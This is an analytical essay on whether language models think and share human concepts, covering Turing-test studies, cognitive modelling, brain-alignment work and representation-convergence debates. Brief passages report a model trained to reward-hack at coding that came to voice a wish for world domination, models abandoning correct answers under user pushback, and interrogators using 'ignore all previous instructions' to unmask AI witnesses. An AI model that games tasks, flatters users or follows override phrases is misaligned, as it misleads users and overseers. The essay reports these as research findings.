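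No such list could exist in practice. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be possible for his argument to work. He is attacking the definition of intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly, and one imaginable exception is enough to refute it.

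This reply succeeds, but it also limits what the example can show. Bootprints across a snowy lake are very good evidence that someone walked there, even though they aren't proof, since someone could have made them with boots on long poles. Sensible conversation could likewise be good evidence of thought without being proof, and a machine that nobody could build does little to weaken that evidence. Existing language models certainly don't work like Block's machine. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, or about one for every 2,500 sensible twenty-word sentences on Block's figures, and the possible conversations made from those sentences are far more numerous.

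One could try to rescue the definition by requiring the machine to converse without such an explosion of storage or search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the new definition refers to what happens inside the machine. He also raises a more practical worry than the complete list, which is that a machine need not be perfect to pass for a person. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine with a modest store of conversations and some tricks might do as well as most people.

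### Evidence from a system trained to imitate

Language models raise a further problem because developers train them on human writing, in which people often explain their reasons, admit doubts and say they have changed their minds. A system that imitates this writing well will produce the same signs of thought whether or not it thinks.

Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

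odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if the system thinks) / P(evidence if it doesn't)

Suppose someone gives even odds that a system thinks, and the system then writes, "I was wrong about the ice, and now I see why." If a thinking system would write this in 50% of such conversations and an unthinking one in 1%, the odds that it thinks rise to 50 to 1. But if an unthinking system trained on human text would write it in 40% of them, the odds rise only to 1.25 to 1. The percentages are invented, but the example illustrates how training on human text can make such output nearly worthless as evidence of thought. That training is not itself evidence that the system doesn't think.

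The usual counterargument is that nothing could reproduce some kinds of text well without thinking. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point out that some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. Grzankowski and colleagues add that predicting the next token is many different tasks, including arithmetic when a model correctly continues "2 + 2 =" and logic when it completes a syllogism about Socrates. A model could have memorised such familiar examples, so they aren't convincing. Larger sums are a better example, because there are about eight billion ways to add one five-digit number to another, and a model that reliably gets them right can't have seen most of them.

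The imitation problem is much worse for some kinds of behaviour than others. A model can copy the phrase "now I see why" from people who did see why, but a new problem has no existing answer to copy. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on people's descriptions of what they feel may completely explain why a model produces similar descriptions. They don't think that training explains away reasoning in the same way, because a model may learn to reason from examples of reasoning.

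It can be hard to tell whether a problem is new. A well-known riddle describes a car crash that kills a father and injures his son, after which a surgeon refuses to operate and says, "That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models have given this answer even to altered versions where the mother died in the crash or the surgeon is explicitly a man. They compare this to a mistake that people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Such a slip doesn't show that a person or a model never reasons. But the models' mistakes on the altered versions do make their correct answer to the original riddle poor evidence of reasoning.

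Other failures are even weaker evidence about whether a model thinks. Some models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words as a few large tokens and not as letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use the term "performance–existence fallacy" for inferring from bad performance that there is no mind. They note that small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that children have thoughts. But we have plenty of other evidence that children have thoughts. If someone's only reason for thinking that a system can add is that it gets sums right, wrong sums do weaken the case.

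### What a Turing test measures

In Turing's game, a machine succeeds by imitating a person. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. A machine passes if interrogators do no better than random guessing, which would pick the machine half the time.

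Jones and Bergen gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B two kinds of instructions. The basic version instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied background such as recent news. The other version added the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, with only the basic instructions, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that returns stock phrases. Block explains that ELIZA looks for keywords in order of rank. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might return a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father.

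The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the person, over 1,023 games:

| System | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, basic instructions | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% |

Because some critics think five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations and 205 new participants. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the persona. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the person 59% of the time, compared with 56% for Llama and 17% for ELIZA.

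These are clear passes, but they are weak evidence of thought. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, although only GPT-4o can explain a proof. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the best clues, since a witness who didn't know something that any AI would know was probably human. A model therefore had to hide some of its knowledge to pass.

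Questions about human experience were among the least effective at telling humans from models, as we would expect given the imitation problem. Jones and Bergen note that models train on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

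Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and not intelligence. More exactly, it tests how well a witness matches an interrogator's idea of a person, which explains how a machine could beat real people at it. They also argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, because it has to seem more human than the actual person in the other half of the screen. This is reasonable, since keeping up a personality for fifteen minutes while a stranger says whatever he likes takes skill, and the scores are good evidence of it. But Jones and Bergen chose the personality, and without it the models usually did worse than chance.

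### Predicting what people choose

A model can also imitate people by predicting their choices. In *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that they had trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In a typical task, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and gradually learns which one pays better. Centaur learned to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far.

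Binz and colleagues then tested their model, Centaur, on participants whose choices they had held back from training. In nearly every experiment, it predicted these choices better than the mathematical models psychologists had designed for that task. It also predicted people's choices well when a task's cover story used magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a task had three slot machines although the training data had only two. The researchers presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

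Critics replied that a model can predict human behaviour without reproducing the processes that cause it. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory and found that it recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people typically recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give a particular answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, although anyone who understood the new order would have followed it.

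Binz and colleagues had not trained Centaur for either test, but a model that shared the causes of human forgetting would have forgotten the digits without any special training. Good predictions don't require shared causes. A fisherman's wife can predict to the minute when he will come in from the ice, even though she doesn't feel the cold in his feet. Centaur may be very useful to psychologists who want to know how predictable people are in a task, or what their own theories have missed, but its success is weak evidence that it chooses as people do.

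Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, studied the strategies behind players' choices by comparing 251 people with 2,099 separate runs of language models in two games. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while a computer-controlled employer chooses whether to inspect. A simple player learns which choice has had better results. A more sophisticated player tracks how often the employer inspects, and the most sophisticated considers how the employer will react to the player's own choices. Sohail and colleagues wrote a mathematical model of each strategy and checked which best fitted the choices. The model of the most sophisticated strategy best fitted the people's choices.

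GPT-5 earned about as much as the people did, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less. These three improved when Sohail and colleagues had them predict the employer's next move before choosing, and GPT-4.1 reached the human level. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its strategy to its opponent's sophistication and did better than people.

The prediction step may have raised two models' payoffs without making them think about their opponent. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less often than chance. DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so the step may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive. GPT-4.1, however, did predict the employer's moves better than chance. Sohail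 and colleagues point out that a person and a model can make identical choices by different processes. Fitting strategies to choices rules out some of these processes, but several may still fit equally well.

### Taking ordinary descriptions at face value

Cappelen and Dever think that the debate asks too much of behaviour. People say without hesitation that ChatGPT understood a question or made a suggestion, and Cappelen and Dever argue that we should take such descriptions literally. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

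1. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, we can observe that it understands the question and answers it.
2. Mental capacities come in a network. Something that understands and answers questions also has beliefs, and something that has beliefs and makes suggestions has goals.
3. Therefore ChatGPT has beliefs, goals and the rest of what a thinker has.

Cappelen and Dever add that calling the model "just" autocomplete is a fallacy, much like the redescription fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is woven cotton and linen, but it is also money. A sceptic could claim instead that text prediction explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, and that a sceptic who leaves understanding off the list of things to explain has assumed the conclusion.

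Cappelen and Dever's first step is the most doubtful. We can observe answering in a weak sense, as when a ticket machine "answers" a question about the next train, but that requires no understanding. Calling the model's output an answer in the stronger sense already assumes that the model understands. Block's machine would also seem to understand the question until someone looked inside. Cappelen and Dever can fairly reply that an observation may turn out to be mistaken and still justify a belief in the meantime, as when someone takes a wax figure for a museum guard. On this reading, we are justified in accepting ordinary descriptions of the machine at first, but what we learn about it can remove that justification.

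Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, doubt that we should presume, even provisionally, that descriptions of models as understanding are true. Cappelen and Dever argue that ELIZA's appearance of understanding soon disappears in conversation, whereas a current model's doesn't. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more consistent performance might only produce a stronger illusion. They call the tendency to see a mind in fluent text linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

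The comparison explains why someone can know exactly how a chatbot works and still feel that it understands. However, we call the face in the cloud an illusion because we already know that clouds have no faces, and we don't yet know whether a model has thoughts. Freire and colleagues allow that some of the descriptions may be correct. Their warning is more useful as advice to look for evidence that doesn't depend on how a conversation feels.

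Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, warns against the same inference in reverse. He suggests that when models talk like people, people may start to believe that humans think like language models, though he has no direct evidence yet of how common this belief is. He is right that similar output doesn't establish similar processes. Someone who rejects the inference from fluent text to human-like thought therefore can't use the same text to show that human thought is only word prediction.

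### Explaining a mind and explaining it away

Many sceptics base their case on how models work or how they were trained. Grzankowski and colleagues call these debunking arguments and divide them into two groups. In the first, sceptics argue that a model's training or mechanism explains its behaviour so well that there is no need to suppose it has a mind. In the second, they argue that the training or mechanism rules out a mind, for example because understanding requires a body or a history of real conversation.

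A debunking explanation makes a mind superfluous only if it competes with the explanation that mentions the mind and is better than it. Often the two don't compete. A neuroscientist might explain in terms of nerve cells why the fisherman turned back, and it could still be true that he turned back because he believed the ice was thin. The debunking explanation also isn't always better. "It multiplies matrices" is true of a language model whatever it outputs, so it doesn't help predict what the model will output. "It can work out what other people believe" is more likely to be false, but it predicts that the model will solve further puzzles about people's beliefs. Arguments for exclusion have a different weakness, since they depend on a premise about what thought requires, which cognitive science hasn't settled.

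This is persuasive against general remarks about matrices and tokens, but explaining how Block's machine works does refute the claim that it thinks. A computer can look up an entry in a table by multiplying the table by a list that has a single 1 and otherwise zeros. We therefore can't tell from "It multiplies matrices" whether a system looks up its replies or works them out. To debunk the claim that a model thinks, someone would have to explain what the multiplications achieve, which researchers can learn only by studying the inside of the model.

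Grzankowski and colleagues defend "modest inflationism", the view that everyday practice gives us some reason to credit models with undemanding states, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires, but not with consciousness. They grant that an account of belief in terms of content and functional role may be incomplete for humans, but think it still describes a simpler state that a model could share with us.

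Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about beliefs and desires. They think there is a strong case that models have inner states representing the world. But beliefs and desires must also guide action, and a thinker's actions must be stable enough for the same aims to explain many of them. Coding agents provide some evidence of this. They divide a large job into parts, write and test programs, and revise the plan when a test fails. This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning what the agent is trying to do.

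Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set an agent's goals, that an agent may keep no memory from one session to the next, and that a small change of wording can produce quite different behaviour. The first point seems weak, since employees also get many of their goals from someone else. The last is much harder to answer. If the fisherman called the ice safe or unsafe depending on how people phrased the question, we would doubt that he had any settled belief about it. A similar doubt applies to the models that dropped correct answers as soon as a user questioned them.

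### The network and the character

Unstable behaviour may also mean that we have attributed beliefs to the wrong thing. When GPT-4.5 passed for a shy young person who used slang, its messages seemed to express that person's opinions, but no such person existed. Interrogators took the same network for a human in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. If the messages revealed anyone's thoughts, it isn't obvious whether those thoughts were the network's or the character's.

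In 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic proposed that users of AI assistants are in effect talking to a simulated character. On their persona selection model, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and robots from science fiction. Posttraining then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One piece of evidence is that a model trained to cheat on programming tasks also began to express a wish for world domination. This is easier to explain if training favoured the sort of character who cheats than if the model had learned only a programming habit. When researchers explicitly asked for the cheating, so that it no longer suggested bad character, the wider effect largely disappeared.

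Comparing the Assistant to a fictional character and the network to its author suggests that only the network could think, since Arthur Conan Doyle worked out Sherlock Holmes's deductions. An author who knows the ice will break can also write a character who is sure it will hold, so the Assistant's statements might not express what the network represents as true. But Conan Doyle had opinions and aims of his own, and it is unclear whether a network has any. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is an agent with its own aims that uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network has no aims, much like a computer's operating system, and the Assistant is the only agent.

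On the second view, the comparison with Holmes fails because there is no author with beliefs separate from the character's. A functionalist could then say that the Assistant believes the ice is thin if some state of the network plays the role of that belief while the network is producing the Assistant. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a related answer to the problem of instability, that each conversation creates a separate agent. One agent might want to win at chess and another to finish a poem, and neither has to care about the other's goal. They suggest that all the conversations may instead serve one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, in which case some of the inconsistent answers would be lies. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same aim still explains what a model does when its character changes.

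Whether a machine thinks as we do can also depend on whether we mean the Assistant or the network. If Marks and colleagues are right, the Assistant resembles a person because the network learned to produce it from what people wrote. The Assistant could have recognisably human beliefs and reasons even if the network produced them in ways no person would. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition may be an example, since the Assistant said it had carried the 1 but the network never did.

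## Whether models arrange concepts as people do

A model that adds without carrying the 1 may still have the same concepts of numbers as a pupil who carries it. Nobody can observe a concept directly, so psychologists often ask people which things seem alike. If a frozen lake seems more like a pond to one person and more like a skating rink to another, they probably arrange their concepts differently. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and also measure how similar its activations are for different things.

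### The odd one out

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared two models with people on a task in which participants get three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The third object shows which features a participant relies on. An almond and a cow may go together as natural things when the third object is a satellite, but if it is a walnut, the cow is the odd one out.

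The study used 1,854 everyday objects. These make about 1.06 billion possible trios, so Du and colleagues used a sample of 4.7 million, for which an earlier study had collected answers from 12,340 people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered from short written descriptions of the objects, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw pictures, as people had. (Both models are now several generations old.)

A program then searched for a small set of dimensions that would explain the people's choices and, separately, those of each model. It gave every object a score on each dimension and adjusted the scores until objects that scored highly on the same dimensions were mostly the ones that participants had kept together. Sixty-six dimensions were enough in each case. Most were easy to name from their highest-scoring objects. The almond, for example, scored highly on a food dimension, and the satellite on dimensions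 for electronics and flying.

Of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology. People also had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, whereas the models tended to have narrower categories, such as livestock, headwear and frozen treats. In one trio, people apparently grouped two objects because they were red, while GPT-3.5 relied on whether objects were protective.

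GPT-3.5 may still have had the concept of red, because the task shows only which features a participant used, not every feature they could have used. GPT-3.5 also worked from general definitions, which rarely mention colour, while people were looking at a photograph of a red thing. Du and colleagues say that giving a text model descriptions of the particular images brings its choices closer to people's. The gap fits what Xu and colleagues found about sensory concepts, but some of it probably comes from how the study presented the objects.

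How closely a model matches people can also depend on whether similarities are calculated from its answers or its activations. For 48 of the objects, Du and colleagues used every possible trio and calculated how often each pair stayed together. The resulting similarities correlated with the human ones at 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, and at 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, a small model that takes in images. When they used the models' activations instead, the correlations were 0.49 for Llama and 0.42 for Qwen2-VL.

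Du and colleagues also compared the models' dimensions, and those from human choices, with brain scans of people looking at photographs. When they compared patterns of similarity, GPT-3.5's dimensions matched the brain about 60% as well as the human ones did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When they used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain, GPT-3.5's did 90% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's nearly matched them. How human-like a model appears therefore depends on the method of comparison, even when the model, objects and scans are the same.

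### Robins and penguins

People judge how typical an item is of a category, as well as whether it belongs. Most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch collected such ratings in the 1970s. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models using her data and a similar set, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

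The first test was whether the models group words into the same categories as people do. A standard program grouped words whose activations were close together. At each model's best layer, the groups' agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The second test was whether the models order the members within a category as people do, for example whether the activations for "robin" are closer to those for "bird" than the activations for "penguin" are. For most of the models that generate text, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.15.

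Some much simpler systems did as well or better. Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. They rivalled current models on the boundaries and reached about 0.25 to 0.40 on the internal order. Recovering human categories seems to take little more than tracking which words occur together. People put that information into the text, and a system can extract it without being able to draw conclusions about birds.

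The weak result on robins and penguins may not hold for models' answers, because Shani and colleagues measured distances between activations. Qwen2-VL's answers were closer to human judgements than its distances were. A model might likewise place "robin" and "penguin" equally near "bird" and still answer that the robin is the more typical bird. The method also requires access to activations, so they could not use it on closed models such as GPT-5.

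Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information aggressively while people keep more nuance. They base this on a score for any way of grouping items, where lower is better:

score = bits needed to say which group an item is in + average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group

If eight items are split into two groups of four, it takes one bit to identify which group an item is in. With four groups of two, it takes two bits, but the items in smaller groups can be closer together, which lowers the second part of the score. The models' groups always scored better than the human categories.

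That comparison favours the models. The distances in the second part are between a model's own activations, and the sorting program chose its groups to make those distances small, whereas the human categories were not chosen that way. We should expect the program's groups to score better whatever human concepts are like. The evidence on boundaries and internal order doesn't depend on this score.

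### Matching the brain

*High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports perhaps the best-known recent match between a language model and the brain. Eight people had their brains scanned while they looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. The model, MPNet, had learned from text alone and received only captions that other people had written for the photographs. Doerig and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of scenes was in the brain activity and in the model's activations, then correlated the two sets of similarities, much as Laakso and Cottrell had done with their colour networks. The model matched the brain across a wide range of areas that handle the later stages of vision. The match was close enough that a program could use a person's brain activity to pick a fitting description of the scene out of 3.1 million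 captions.

Doerig and colleagues then removed information from the captions to find out what the match depended on. The full caption matched the brain better than a list of the objects in the scene, the verbs alone, or an average over the separate words. It also matched better than the nouns alone, except in the earliest visual areas. This rules out the possibility that the match arises merely because the brain and the model both register which objects are in the picture, such as a dog.

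But the model matched the brain about equally well when the words of each caption were in a random order, and its activations for the scrambled captions correlated with those for the originals at 0.91. "A man pulls a dog out of the ice" and "A dog pulls a man out of the ice" contain the same concepts but express very different thoughts. A match that barely depends on word order can be evidence that the model and the brain arrange concepts similarly, but it is hardly evidence that they combine them into the same thoughts. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that a language model's match to the brain depended almost entirely on the model's first layer, before the model had done much to combine the words, and compares the match to a "bag-of-concepts".

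According to *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), all the earlier results in this line of research came from one collection of captions and one set of brain scans. That study used the same scans with new captions written by AI models, and these often predicted brain activity better than the human captions had. The match therefore doesn't depend on the exact words people chose, but we can't yet be confident that it holds for other people and other pictures.

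### A baseline that knows no language

Other researchers have compared models with the brains of people reading or listening. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL, an early language model, could account for all the explainable variation in one set of recordings. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, traced much of this success to how the test divided the data.

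To test such a model, researchers use part of the recordings to learn how its activations relate to brain activity, then check the predictions on the rest. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the two parts at random, so sentences from one passage often ended up in both. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Anyone who knows the activity during the third and fifth sentences of a passage can make a good guess about the activity during the fourth without reading it.

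Hadidi and colleagues showed how much this matters with a baseline that contains no information about language and simply treats nearby sentences in a passage as similar. With the random division, it predicted brain activity as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three sets of recordings. When they kept whole passages together, the baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed clearly above the baseline's. Models that take context into account still did better than systems with one fixed list of numbers per word. A real relationship therefore remained, but it was weaker than the original results had suggested.

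Stricter tests find even less alignment between models and brains. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required a model's activations to predict brain recordings better than several controls, such as random numbers and the model's own activations shifted in time. Among other conditions, the model also had to reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains. None of the 146 combined results passed. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) used the same three main sets of recordings and reports a more positive result. In that study, 67 of 432 results held up against matched controls, but the average improvement over a simple baseline was indistinguishable from zero.

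A strict test is only useful if human brains pass it. Jia checked this by using one brain recording in place of the model. In one dataset, repeated recordings matched each other well enough to pass the test of similarity patterns, but in another, recordings from different people did not. If one listener's brain can fail to match another's, a model's failure on the same measure is weak evidence that the model is unlike a person. The failure may have more to do with how hard it is to compare electrodes in different heads.

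### The argument from a shared world

Besides comparing models with people directly, one can argue that any good learner will end up with roughly the same concepts because every learner faces the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave this idea its best-known form in 2024, with what they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of a deeper reality. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

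1. Photographs and texts are different effects of the same world.
2. A model that learns to predict either kind of data does better if it represents the world that produced them.
3. The more tasks a model has to do well, the fewer ways of representing the world will serve for all of them.
4. Therefore, as models become more capable, their representations will become more alike, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

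Huh and colleagues tested the conclusion with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model received the pictures and a language model received the captions. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the activations of each model and counted how many neighbours the two lists had in common. If a picture of a frozen lake and its caption had two of their ten neighbours in common, the score for that item was 0.2. Averaged over all items, the score is

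overlap = average of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

where k is the number of neighbours, here ten. They did this for every pair of layers in the two models and reported the best score.

The scores rose with the language models' capability, as the hypothesis predicts, but they were still low. The highest was about 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still to explain.

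### How much agreement to expect by chance

A score of 0.16 means little without knowing what unrelated models would score. Suppose there are 1,001 items, so each has 1,000 possible neighbours. If two models are unrelated, each of an item's ten nearest neighbours in the first model has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among its ten nearest in the second, so the expected overlap is 0.01. With n items and k neighbours each, the chance level is k/(n−1). With 1,001 items, 0.16 is about sixteen times chance, though choosing the best pair of layers will have raised the score a little.

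The chance level for measures that compare neighbours doesn't depend on how many units the models have. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that it does for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. One popular measure of this kind, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar each pair of items is in one model with how similar it is in the other. Its chance level grows with the number of units. Two networks that produced only random numbers for 1,001 items would score about 0.09 with 100 units each, but about 0.5 with 1,000 units each. Larger models have more units in each layer, so their scores rise even if their arrangements have nothing in common.

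Depth has a similar effect. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144, just as the tallest person in a town is usually taller than the tallest person in a street.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what scores chance alone produces. They took the level that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time as the new zero:

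corrected score = (score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

A negative result counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.55 becomes 0.1.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how closely three measures of agreement followed the ability of the language model, as a correlation:

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
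|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | Which items are nearest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | How well one arrangement fits onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |

So better language models match vision models more closely in which things they place near each other, but most of the apparent trend in overall geometry disappeared. Gröger and colleagues also found that the distances between close neighbours did not match across models. Two models can rank things in the same order of closeness while placing them at different distances. In one model, a pond might be at distance 1 from a lake, a river at 2 and a car at 10. In another, the distances might be 1, 5 and 6. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, since Aristotle was Plato's student and wrote about relations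 between things.

### The replies of autumn 2026

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap compares small regions and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA compares the whole arrangement and depends on exact similarities. To separate these differences, You and colleagues devised a measure that compares the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances.

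For each model, You et al. found the network of links that connects every item with the shortest total length. For 1,024 items, this network has 1,023 links. They then counted the links that two models had in common. After correction for chance, the overlap remained and generally grew with the models' ability. When they also required the links to have similar lengths, agreement fell and the trend flattened, as it did when they compared neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart things are.

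But their requirement on lengths is very strict. Even at the middle of their three settings, a shared road counts for about 0.37 if its lengths in the two models differ by 1%, and for almost nothing if they differ by 10%. Few people would require two friends' concepts to match so closely. Such a strict standard was bound to reduce agreement, so the flattening of the trend is more informative than the fall in agreement.

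Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied to both papers in October. They note that the shortest road network always includes the road from each village to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of models they studied, these roads made up about 88% of the roads the two networks shared. The measure of global structure therefore mostly measures nearest neighbours again. The models shared more of the remaining roads than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grew with model size.

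They also argue that the correction for chance can remove a real trend. In an invented example, one pair of layers scores 0.5 where chance would give 0.1, and another pair scores 0.45 where chance would give 0.4. The correction uses the best real score, 0.5, and the best chance score, 0.4, which gives (0.5 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. But those two scores come from different pairs of layers. The first pair would score (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 0.44, if it were corrected by its own chance level.

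For the LLaMA-1 family of models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, which would suggest that better models agree less. But Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's own features, without measuring agreement between models. That is good evidence that the correction itself caused the drop. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best, the trend in CKA kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is an open question, and they seem to be right, since Gröger and colleagues showed only that the original evidence for it was unsound.

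Earlier in 2026, Koepke and colleagues had also challenged the evidence from neighbours. They found that neighbour overlap collapses on much larger collections of pictures unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grows in proportion. Shi and colleagues think this is at least partly because the test becomes harder. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest to a frozen lake are the closest 1%, and may simply be other wintry scenes. Among a million, they are the closest 0.001%, perhaps all of fishermen on frozen lakes at dusk, and a caption may not contain enough detail to rank them as the picture does. When Shi and colleagues kept k at a fixed proportion of the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in most of their tests. Models may therefore agree about what is broadly similar but disagree about fine distinctions. Shani and colleagues found roughly the same pattern when they compared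 models with people.

### Same neighbours, different things

As with the identical triangles for dogs and apples, a match doesn't show what the matching states are about. Landau and Keren add a problem that Fodor raised for theories of content. Suppose a state in a vision model becomes active when the model receives a picture of a dog or of a horse in bad light. We could say the state represents dogs and the model sometimes mistakes a horse for one. We could also say it represents dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, in which case the model never makes a mistake. The correlation fits both descriptions equally well, so it can't show which is right. A second model with a matching state doesn't help, because the same question arises for that one.

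Landau and Keren suggest judging what a state represents by looking at what the rest of the system does with it. If the model uses the state to predict barking, and training corrects the model whenever the animal turns out to be a horse, we have a reason to say that the state represents dogs. They therefore recommend studying what matching states do in particular tasks. They argue that the evidence so far is compatible with the modest conclusion that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, but doesn't show that the models are approaching the structure of reality.

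The modest conclusion still matters for shared concepts because a match between very large arrangements can be evidence that they concern the same things, as we saw with Churchland's unlabelled shapes. The researchers in these experiments also knew which caption belonged to which picture, so they weren't matching by shape alone. When a language model and a vision model both put frozen lakes near glaciers, the simplest explanation is that something about frozen lakes led both to do so.

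It is less clear that the "something" is the world alone. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they chose to photograph lakes and glaciers rather than a particular patch of mud. Some of the vision models were also trained on labels or captions that people wrote. The agreement could therefore reflect a human way of dividing up the world that is present in both kinds of data. That would support the view that models share our concepts, but it would undermine the claim that any good learner must arrive at them. Testing that claim would require models trained on data that people had done little to select, such as unedited sonar recordings from the sea floor.

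Models could also arrange concepts like each other without arranging them as people do. According to *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2026), it is unclear whether the structure that artificial systems seem to converge on also emerges in human brains and behaviour. If representations become more alike as learners become more capable, people may be among the less capable learners, and the best models could come to resemble each other more and us less.

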